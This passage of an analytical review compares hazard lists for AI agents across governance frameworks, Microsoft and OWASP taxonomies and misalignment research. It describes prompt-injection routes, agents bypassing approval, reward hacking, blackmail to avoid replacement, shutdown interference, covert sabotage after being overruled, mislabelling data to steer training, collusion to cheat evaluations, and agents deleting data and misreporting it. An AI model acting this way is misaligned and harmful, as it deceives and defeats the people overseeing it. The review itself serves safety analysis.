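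In a smaller exercise with a similar result, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant that the instrument did not address the risk, and 3 meant that it had both safeguards and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. Instruments that specialise would probably score low on average, so the figure does not show that each of them should cover more.

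### What the Eticas crosswalk shows

In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with their own category for agents, "Agentic AI", and looking for matches in 18 external frameworks. The category covers autonomous actions, tool use and problems between agents. For each framework, their table records the strongest match with any part of the category.

| Best match to "Agentic AI" | Frameworks |
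|---|---|
| Close or exact | AIUC-1, a standard with controls for agents; the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile; the agentic top ten from the security group OWASP; IBM's AI Risk Atlas; AIR 2024 |
| Weaker only | EU AI Act; the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency |
| None | ISO/IEC 42001; the Council of Europe's AI convention; four IEEE standards; NIST's generative AI profile; the OECD principles; China's TC260 framework; the W3C's privacy vocabulary; the MIT Repository |

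Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that only IBM's atlas and the frameworks written for agents cover agents directly, and that all of these date from 2025 or later. They attribute the gap to timing, since binding rules take years to negotiate and agents came into wide use in about eighteen months.

AIR 2024 does not fit this account. It is older than the frameworks they name, and its entries come from laws and company policies, yet their table lists it as a close match. This is probably because it has a category for the autonomous unsafe operation of systems. One close match is enough to give a framework the top mark for the whole agent category, so a taxonomy that covers only unsafe autonomy can score the same as one that also covers tools, memory and collusion. The text may use a stricter standard for direct coverage than the table, but readers cannot tell from the table what counts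 as direct.

The blank for the MIT Repository is harder to explain. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they used its fourth version, which includes a subdomain for multi-agent risks. Hung and colleagues define this subdomain as covering conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The Eticas category has a section on coordination failures, conflicting objectives and cascading failures across groups of agents. The two overlap enough for a broad or related match to be reasonable, so the blank looks like an oversight or an outdated mapping.

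Auditors at Eticas made the mappings by hand and treat them as tentative. Each cell in a crosswalk records a judgment that two descriptions are close enough to match, and another reviewer could judge differently. A reader who wants to know whether AIR 2024 covers agents therefore needs to see the two matched entries and the reason for matching them, not just the letter in the table.

The result also depends on which categories the table includes as rows. Galdon Clavell and colleagues place the loss of meaningful human control in a separate category, "Autonomy and Agency", which is still under development and absent from the table. The AI Act's human oversight duty could match that category well, so the Act's weak score under "Agentic AI" does not measure everything in the Act that bears on agents.

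A crosswalk that starts from one taxonomy cannot reveal hazards missing from that taxonomy, because it has no rows for them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognise this and also check their Eticas list against all 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. The list covers seven directly and four partly, and omits intellectual property. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal missing agent hazards because, according to their table, the NIST profile has no match for the list's agent category.

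### How far existing duties reach

Many laws apply to agents without mentioning them. For example, a supplier can claim interest on a late payment whether a clerk or an agent caused the delay. The AI Act defines an AI system as one with varying levels of autonomy that may adapt after deployment, which covers most agents. Nannini and colleagues connect nine kinds of agent deployment to laws that the agents' actions already trigger.

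AGORA mostly leaves out such general laws, so the MIT and CSET mapping cannot show their effect. For example, Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with a survey of 272 experts, who gave finance and insurance a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. In each broad area of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents mention the sector. But banks already have to follow extensive rules, many of which would still apply if an agent did the work.

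This is a strong reply to the claim that agents operate outside the law, but it is less useful to an analyst who needs a hazard list. Technology-neutral duties last longer because they don't specify how a failure happens, which a tester of agents often needs to know.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added the duty to share failure modes and postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, the criticisms of Articles 14 and 15 mostly concern rules that do not yet bind anyone, and there is still time to improve the guidance on them.

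Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for these duties to address agents explicitly. They suggest starting with how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how a company should manage data the agent collects continuously, and how to judge accuracy when a task has no clear right answer. They also want guidance for model developers on risks that arise only when agents interact. Developers already assess loss of control under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Gardhouse and Oueslati say the code does not explain how to reduce risks between agents.

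Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, so analysts can use it to find hazards to consider, but it creates no legal duty to prevent them. China issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the TC260 document in the Eticas crosswalk, in September 2025. The crosswalk records no agent match for it, but given how the crosswalk treats the MIT Repository, that blank is only weak evidence that the Chinese framework ignores agents.

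Legislation is usually slower than guidance. Hung and colleagues found that several American measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. A company could connect its invoice agent to a new tool in an afternoon. Even if a legislature responded to every accident, testers would have to learn about new agent hazards from engineers and incident reports until it passed a law.

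## How lists of AI agent failures held up after a year of use

Engineers' lists have gaps too. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of AI agent failures in April 2025 and added to it in June 2026. The additions cover what the original list left out or described too loosely.

### Microsoft's list of April 2025

Bryan, Severi and colleagues developed the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by using FMEA on existing agents and on ones they expected companies to build. They interviewed outside developers, reviewed code, tried to make agents fail and consulted teams across Microsoft. Agents differ too much in design to share one parts list, so the researchers worked from five abilities that most agents have: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating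 with other agents. The taxonomy describes each failure and gives a sample scenario, but omits the severity, occurrence and detection scores of an ordinary FMEA.

The list sorts 27 failures by whether they affect security or safety, and by whether they are novel or existing. Microsoft defines a security failure as one that compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance when an attacker changes the agent's goal. A safety failure often harms users or society, for instance by giving some users worse service than others. A failure is "novel" if it occurs only in agents, and "existing" if it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents.

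| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, such as an agent putting its objective before people's safety | 6, such as an impostor agent joining a group of agents |
| Existing | 7, such as an agent misreading an instruction | 10, such as an outsider planting instructions in an agent's memory |

Bryan and colleagues treat misalignment as an effect that a failure can have, not as one of the 27 failures. They list it as a possible effect of all six novel security failures, which involve attackers, but of none of the four novel safety failures. Yet one of those safety failures is a good example of misalignment. An agent has to add new entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the existing entries. Nobody intended it to make room that way, but the effects listed are harm to users and loss of their trust.

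The entry on memory has a similar limit. It describes an attacker adding malicious content to the agent's memory, which Bryan and colleagues demonstrate on an email assistant by hiding commands in an ordinary-looking message. A tester who followed the entry would send the invoice agent a similar message and check what it stored. She would have no reason to check the notes the agent writes after a normal day's invoices, such as the mistaken one about instalments.

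### What twelve months of red teaming added

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version of the taxonomy as largely forward-looking. The second version is based on a year of attacks against deployed agents and adds seven failure modes. The right-hand column compares each new one with the text of the first version.

| Added failure mode | What happens | In the first version? |
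|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin, carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Described more broadly, as a compromised tool |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Described more broadly, as a compromised agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and another agent believes it | Described more broadly, as impersonation and incorrect permissions |
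| Computer-use visual attack | Screen content that looks harmless to people carries instructions for the agent | Missed |
| Session context contamination | Something an attacker introduces early in a session biases the agent's later steps | Missed |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Too new to describe in detail |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval | Missed |

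The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the usual way to connect a model to outside tools. Microsoft notes that its first entry on compromised tools came before the industry had standardised on such protocols. Few agents used them then, so the analysts could hardly have described how a malicious server overrides a trusted one.

The supply chain entry is harder to judge. Microsoft calls it novel because tool descriptions did not exist as a target until agents began reading them from outside registries. But the first version already described how a compromised tool could feed an agent new instructions. Moving those instructions from the tool's response to its description changes the hazard less than it changes where a tester has to look.

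New technology does less to explain why the first version missed visual attacks. Microsoft says agents that operate a computer through its screen "moved from research to production" during the year, so researchers already had them when the first version came out. That version was also supposed to cover future agents, and it did warn about instructions hidden in any data source an agent reads. This includes screens, but few testers would have thought of them from that description.

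Session contamination needed no new technology. FMEA's step-by-step approach may partly explain the gap, because no single step in this attack looks clearly wrong. Microsoft's red team found that detecting the attack requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems they attacked did not do.

The list has no entry on disclosure, probably because Bryan and colleagues left out problems that agents inherit from language models unless an agent made them different in some way. When a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, it mostly damages its maker's reputation, so the problem may have seemed too ordinary to include. The red team later found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on details that the agent had disclosed, often simply because the team had asked.

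The first version covered the failures that turned out to be most common. It had an entry for bypassing human approval, the safeguard that red teamers got past most consistently. It also had entries for instructions hidden in outside content and for memory poisoning, which the red team saw often, frequently together. In its announcement, Microsoft says the year's work "falsified" some of the original predictions but doesn't say which, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 27 entries were false alarms.

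### Lists built in other ways

OWASP, the security organisation in the Eticas crosswalk, relied on agreement among experts. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of research and review with input from over 100 people and organisations. The result, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce with examples from real incidents, consists of ten entries:

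- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

This way of building a list is good at identifying current attacks. OWASP listed goal hijacking and supply chain attacks in December 2025, six months before Microsoft added them. However, Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on OWASP's review board, and each group refers to the other's work. A hazard's appearance on both lists is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if the groups had worked independently.

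The ten entries also overlap. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP links prompt injection to six of them. Misalignment has no entry of its own and falls under "rogue agents", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as covering "compromised or misaligned agents". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that this entry concerns how the agent behaves after it has gone astray, whatever the cause. This suits a security team that has to contain the agent quickly. But an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether somebody hijacked the agent or it went wrong unaided, and the heading doesn't distinguish between the two.

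*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper from Singapore, starts from the system. Its Agentic Risk and Capability framework divides an agent into four components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), three aspects of design, and 13 capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions. For each of these 20 elements, the analyst considers three failure modes: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The analyst then picks the result from nine categories. The paper calls these results hazards, but most, such as data breaches and danger to users, are closer to harms.

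The advantage is that the framework covers the agent's own failure under every element. Its entry on memory includes false information stored "intentionally or inadvertently", so it covers the wrong note about instalments that Microsoft's entry leaves out. A developer with no security training can also say whether an agent makes payments, even if she could not work out how to attack it.

Khoo and colleagues then narrow the list in two ways that could remove unfamiliar hazards. They suggest keeping only risks supported by research or case studies, so an analyst who thinks of a plausible but undocumented failure may delete it. They also have each organisation set minimum scores for impact and likelihood. In one worked example, a company requires a research agent's risks to score at least 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which cuts the list from 38 applicable risks to ten.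 A failure that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would have been removed, even though it might be the worst thing the agent could do.

Analysing risks by capability can miss hazards that depend on timing or on two capabilities working together. The framework's draft risk register has an entry for business transactions that exceed an agent's approved limits, but if the invoice agent pays the same bill twice, each payment may be within its limits. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of capabilities often create risks that remain after an organisation adds safeguards. They have not yet tested the framework empirically.

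The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built its taxonomy for software that diagnoses what went wrong in an agent's run. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises flat lists for putting prompt injection, a source of risk, next to unauthorised access, a consequence. It separates where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also criticised lists that mix causes with harms.

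With separate axes, the same failure can have different causes. If the invoice agent pays a bill it shouldn't, the harm is financial and the failure may be that it did not check a tool's output, but the source could be a forged document, a corrupted database reply or the agent's own reasoning. The failure axis also includes "inaction", which covers a valid invoice that the agent never pays. The axes are hard to keep separate. *AgentDoG* classes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a type of agent behaviour in a later section.

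Six of the eight entries on the source axis involve malicious instructions or tampering, and a seventh is unreliable information. The last, "inherent agent or LLM failures", groups hallucination, flawed reasoning, choosing the wrong tool and misalignment. An agent that misread the target for clearing invoices would have the same source as one that marked invoices as matched to meet the target, though the repairs would be quite different.

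### Three incidents without an attacker

A fairer test of foresight is whether a list included a failure before it happened. In July 2025, without any attacker involved, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. According to Help Net Security, the assistant also made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

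Microsoft's list, published three months earlier, included this kind of deletion. Besides the agent that clears a database to make room, it describes one that deletes a whole table because it misunderstands "get rid of it". Neither agent ignores a clear instruction, and the closest entry to the false report about recovery is hallucination. A tester working from the list could have checked whether an agent would delete data, but would probably not have checked whether what it said afterwards was true. OWASP and the Singapore framework both cite the Replit incident as an example, so their coverage of it isn't evidence that they would have predicted it.

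Accounts of the December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro differ. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that the outage mainly affected China.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. By Amazon's account, the event was much smaller than the "regional outage" that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe. The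 company has since started requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro deleted anything. Both accounts could be true if Kiro decided to delete an environment and a badly configured role allowed it to. But they lead to different entries on a hazard list. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) treats the event as an AI malfunction. If Amazon files it under access control, an analyst searching Amazon's records for AI agent failures might miss it.

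Microsoft's first list again had a close match, "excessive agency", in which an agent with too little direction goes beyond what people expect of it. In Microsoft's example, a manager asks for advice about an employee who is doing poorly, and the agent fires the employee. The list's entry on incorrect permissions sounds closer to Amazon's explanation, but it requires an attacker who exploits them. The Singapore framework has an entry for overly permissive roles that doesn't require an attacker. OWASP published its list in the same month as the outage, so the Kiro case is little evidence of how well that list anticipated failures.

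The third incident was harder to anticipate. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026 a volunteer rejected a software contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Microsoft's "excessive agency" entry covers this only loosely, because it wouldn't lead a tester to check how an agent treats someone who turns it down. OWASP's "rogue agents" fits better but is just as general. AgentDoG can classify the result as reputational harm, but the source of the failure would again fall under the entry that combines all internal failures.

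Microsoft revised its list four months later, partly because of OpenClaw. The announcement mentions 512 vulnerabilities and 336 malicious plugins but not the article about the volunteer, and none of the seven additions to the list describes anything like it.

### Why attackers get more detail

Microsoft's first version lists 27 failures, and an attacker causes the problem in the description or example of 14 of them. All seven additions describe an attack or something an attacker could use. If Microsoft kept the original entries, the share involving attackers rose from about half to about three-fifths.

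The difference in detail is larger than the difference in numbers. All six novel security failures have the same list of possible effects, and they are separate entries because the attacker gets in by a different route each time. An agent that puts its objective first gets a single entry, whether it deletes a database or releases a harmful compound in an occupied laboratory. That entry attributes the failure to missing safeguards and doesn't distinguish the ways an agent might come to rank its objective so highly. A tester can turn the security entries into six different tests, but has to invent the conditions for testing whether an agent puts its objective first.

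Part of the reason is that red teamers choose a target and try to make the system do something forbidden, so a year of red teaming mostly produces attacks. They can't plan for an agent to misbehave on its own, and might have to watch it do ordinary work for months before it does. The records are also skewed toward attacks. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on agent security draws on numbered software vulnerabilities, companies' security advisories and reports of breaches. An agent that falsely marks invoices as matched would not appear in any of these.

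Academic research on agent security has a related gap. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how slowly the threat develops. Some papers fit more than one category, giving 144 placements in total. Only nine were for threats that both involve several agents, outside suppliers or governance, and either build up across sessions or have no single triggering event. Chu found no benchmark for threats that develop this slowly. The exact count is uncertain because one person did all the sorting and the search left out most industry reports.

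People also disagree about whether unprompted behaviour deserves its own category. Scientific American reports on incidents in which agents built to find software exploits ran in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. One critic objected that calling this "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, saw a further problem in the routes the agents repeatedly chose. Amazon's reply about Kiro is similar to the critic's objection and is partly right, since somebody did give Kiro that access. But if a list records only the human decision, testers using it have no reason to study what the agent does with its access.

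Security teams have good reasons to concentrate on attackers. In March 2026, people downloaded a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks depend on, nearly 47,000 times in three hours. OWASP also argues that the same safeguards work whether or not there is an attacker, because the permissions that let Replit's assistant delete a database would have let an attacker delete it too. Aikido, a security company, describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Following this principle would probably have prevented the Replit deletion. It would probably also have prevented the Kiro outage, whichever account of the outage is correct.

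The principle helps less when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. The invoice agent has to be able to mark invoices as matched. Removing its other access would limit what an attacker could make it do, but would not stop it from falsely marking invoices as matched to meet its target.

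## Misalignment hazards derived from causal models

Researchers had explained why an agent might falsely mark invoices as matched long before any company had such an agent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might therefore close its eyes instead of cleaning. They found this hazard by asking how training with that reward would shape what the robot tries to do. An engineer using FMEA or STPA, by contrast, usually takes an agent's goal from its instructions.

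### From training signal to harm

Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher. An analyst can follow the chain from this training signal to what the model learns, what it then does and whom that harms. Chin maps catastrophic risks in a similar way, from hazard to event to consequence, partly to identify safeguards for particular scenarios. Four such chains account for most of the misalignment hazards that researchers predicted. Applied to the invoice agent, they look like this:

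| Chain | Training signal | What the agent learns | Behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | A score for clearing invoices within two days | To raise the score by any means that works | It marks non-matching invoices as matched | The company overpays |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A reward for correct payments, in data where every familiar supplier is honest | To pay familiar suppliers | It pays a forged invoice in a familiar supplier's name | The forger gets the money |
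| Instrumental goals | A reward for finishing long batches of payments | To finish the batch | It stops the manager from switching it off halfway | The manager cannot prevent wrong payments |
| Deceptive alignment | Corrections whenever trainers see bad behaviour | A goal that the trainers do not share, and how to avoid correction | It behaves well until people stop checking | It misuses the account once nobody is watching |

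Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, needs the fewest assumptions: the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and the system comes across a way to exploit the difference. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) explains how this happens with coding models. Developers take an old version of a software project, ask the model to fix a known bug, and reward it if its solution passes hidden tests. If they have accidentally left later versions in the project's records, the model can find the fix there, and training reinforces copying it just as it would reinforce a real solution.

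In goal misgeneralisation, a model can learn the wrong goal even when the score is perfect, because two goals earn the same reward during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave an early detailed account of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), before the current name was common. This causal chain assumes that the training data does not distinguish between the two goals but situations after release do, and that the model is still competent in those situations.

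Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made the classic argument about instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, since it cannot win games while it is off. The argument assumes that the system plans towards a goal, understands that a shutdown would get in the way, can prevent it, and has no stronger reason to accept it.

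Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues also described in 2019, has the most demanding preconditions. The model must care about outcomes beyond the current round of training, understand that it is in training and what its trainers want, and expect the threat of correction to end eventually. A model that met all three conditions would have a reason to behave well during training whatever its goal was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system reveals its real priorities.

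### Results on reward hacking

Specification gaming now has the best evidence. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks where cheating could earn a reward. They then tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3% before the training to 38% after. This directly tests the first link in the chain, because the researchers changed the training signal and observed the resulting change in behaviour.

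They also taught some copies of the model a set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, before giving them the same training. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, as the reward encouraged, but they continued to cheat less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training.

Gui tested nine coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, after removing the answers and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to shortcuts learned in badly prepared training environments. This explanation is plausible, but unlike Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, Gui's study does not test it, because it observed only models that had already been trained.

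The share of runs with an exploit also varies by model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The causal argument identifies the hazard but gives no way to calculate these rates.

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the attack as the culmination of a reward-hacking operation, with about 700 agents taking part in the attack. An analyst who traced how reward shapes one agent's behaviour could have predicted the cheating, but probably not a message board shared by hundreds of agents.

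### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's best-known test of instrumental goals is its set of "agentic misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned from a fictional company's emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

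Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. NDTV reports 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a more extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most of the models did so when the executive both planned to replace them and had an agenda that conflicted with their goal.

These results fit Omohundro's argument closely, partly because the researchers built its assumptions into the scenario by giving the model an obstacle and a means of removing it. The experiments therefore show what models did when the assumptions held, but provide little evidence of how often those assumptions hold in an ordinary office.

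*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2026 evaluation in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It cautions that choosing to keep running in its own test does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. Omohundro's argument doesn't require that motive, since an unfinished task is reason enough to avoid being switched off. But a model might also treat the instruction to finish as more important than the instruction to stop. A tester could distinguish these explanations by arranging for another system to complete the task after the shutdown. If the model still interfered, concern for the task would be a less likely reason. The manager of an invoice agent would want to know about the interference whichever explanation is right.

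The evidence on deceptive alignment is less complete. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes a model that Anthropic had allowed to learn to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. The model deceived the user about its goal, but any monitor could have read the plan in its reasoning. Evans thinks current models are not very strategic, and that reading their reasoning is a useful but unreliable way to catch them.

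Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether models would act to influence training. They showed models transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, but only 3% of the time when told that a "compliant" label would do so.

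The models' answers changed with the expected effect on training, which is consistent with the argument about deceptive alignment. However, the models were protecting refusals that many people would approve of, and they often explained what they were doing in their reasoning. With a stricter definition of non-compliance, the Claude models' error rates fell to between 7% and 23%, although several then often declined to give a label.

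### Contrived scenarios and role-play

Critics say that the blackmail experiments were too artificial to reveal much about real agents. Anthropic partly conceded this at the time, saying that it had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and calling the setup with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". But it argued that the similar behavior of models from different developers suggested a fundamental risk. That answers the objection that one company had trained its model badly, but not the objection that the experiments were artificial, because all 16 models could have responded in the same way to the same strange situation.

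The case of the OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software volunteer is a better reply, because no researcher arranged the situation, although it is only one case. Lynch and colleagues say the agent did this to pressure him into reversing his rejection of its contribution. As in the blackmail scenario, a person was blocking what the agent was trying to do, and the agent targeted that person's reputation.

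Lynch and colleagues also tested scenarios that left the agent more alternatives. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to a training experiment and been overruled by the project leader, but could still refuse to take part. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. The researchers warn against using these rates to rank models because they had searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

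An artificial scenario weakens the percentage more than it weakens the hazard list entry. An entry should state the conditions that produced the behaviour, so an analyst can check whether her system meets them. The invoice agent has a target to meet and a manager who can switch it off, but it reads only the accounts mailbox. Giving it access to the whole company's email would bring it much closer to the blackmail scenario.

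Another objection is that the models were playing a part. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, largely accept this for Anthropic's own models. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools. They suggest that when Claude acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI behaves in such stories. Much of what it had learned probably came from science fiction.

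Two experiments tested this idea. In the first, researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, and the model misbehaved more often. In the second, they trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%.

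An agent that is playing a villain can still send the threatening email, so the hazard belongs on the list whatever the cause. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right, the models did what Omohundro's argument predicted at least partly for a reason the argument did not include, so a correct prediction supports a causal model less than it first appears to. The cause also affects the remedy, because better stories might do little to change an agent that had worked out for itself that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. Both explanations can be true, and the misbehaviour remained fairly common even when the AI was called Claude.

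A related objection is that models misbehave because they suspect they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to settle whether suspicion caused the sabotage. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during security exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic adds that the models never departed from the exercises they had been given and that it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

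Newer models do much better on the original test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov and colleagues' work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in that test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which presents a method for guiding models' ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on several companies' models and mostly got refusals. It concludes that a real test would now need harder and less public scenarios.

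A near-perfect score on a well-known test can also mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models did. A company that removed blackmail from its hazard list because of the score could have missed the related problems that remained.

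### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a kind of misalignment that none of the four chains had led anyone to test for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they came across it while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models, which means they trained them further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

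As expected, the models learned to write insecure code. But when the team asked one to rate its own alignment, it answered only 40 out of 100, so they began asking about other topics. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of her husband feed him muffins containing antifreeze. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

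Evans, who worked on the study, describes two comparisons that help narrow down the cause. The effect disappeared when the team replaced the flawed code with secure code. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the assistant gives it to someone who has not asked for it and may not notice the flaws.

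According to the team's announcement, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), before publishing they gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans also knows of no theory that predicted the effect.

Some people said afterwards that the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a critic who argued that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans answered by pointing to the survey, which is a good reply because people easily overestimate what they would have predicted once they know the answer. But Evans also calls it a "little survey", so it can't show that nobody would have predicted the result.

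Within months, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found patterns associated with particular kinds of character, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on about 200 good examples also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

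On this account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, and narrow training on bad behaviour brings out a bad one. Evans suggests that the change is so broad because a generally malicious assistant fits what the model has already learned more easily than one that is kind and honest in everything except Python code.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking that structure during the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developers could remove the broad misalignment and still teach the task. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model.

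Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how closely the original model's internal representation of a question resembled its representation of the training examples. The closer the match, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Their method can predict which questions will get harmful answers before training starts, but they developed it after others had discovered emergent misalignment.

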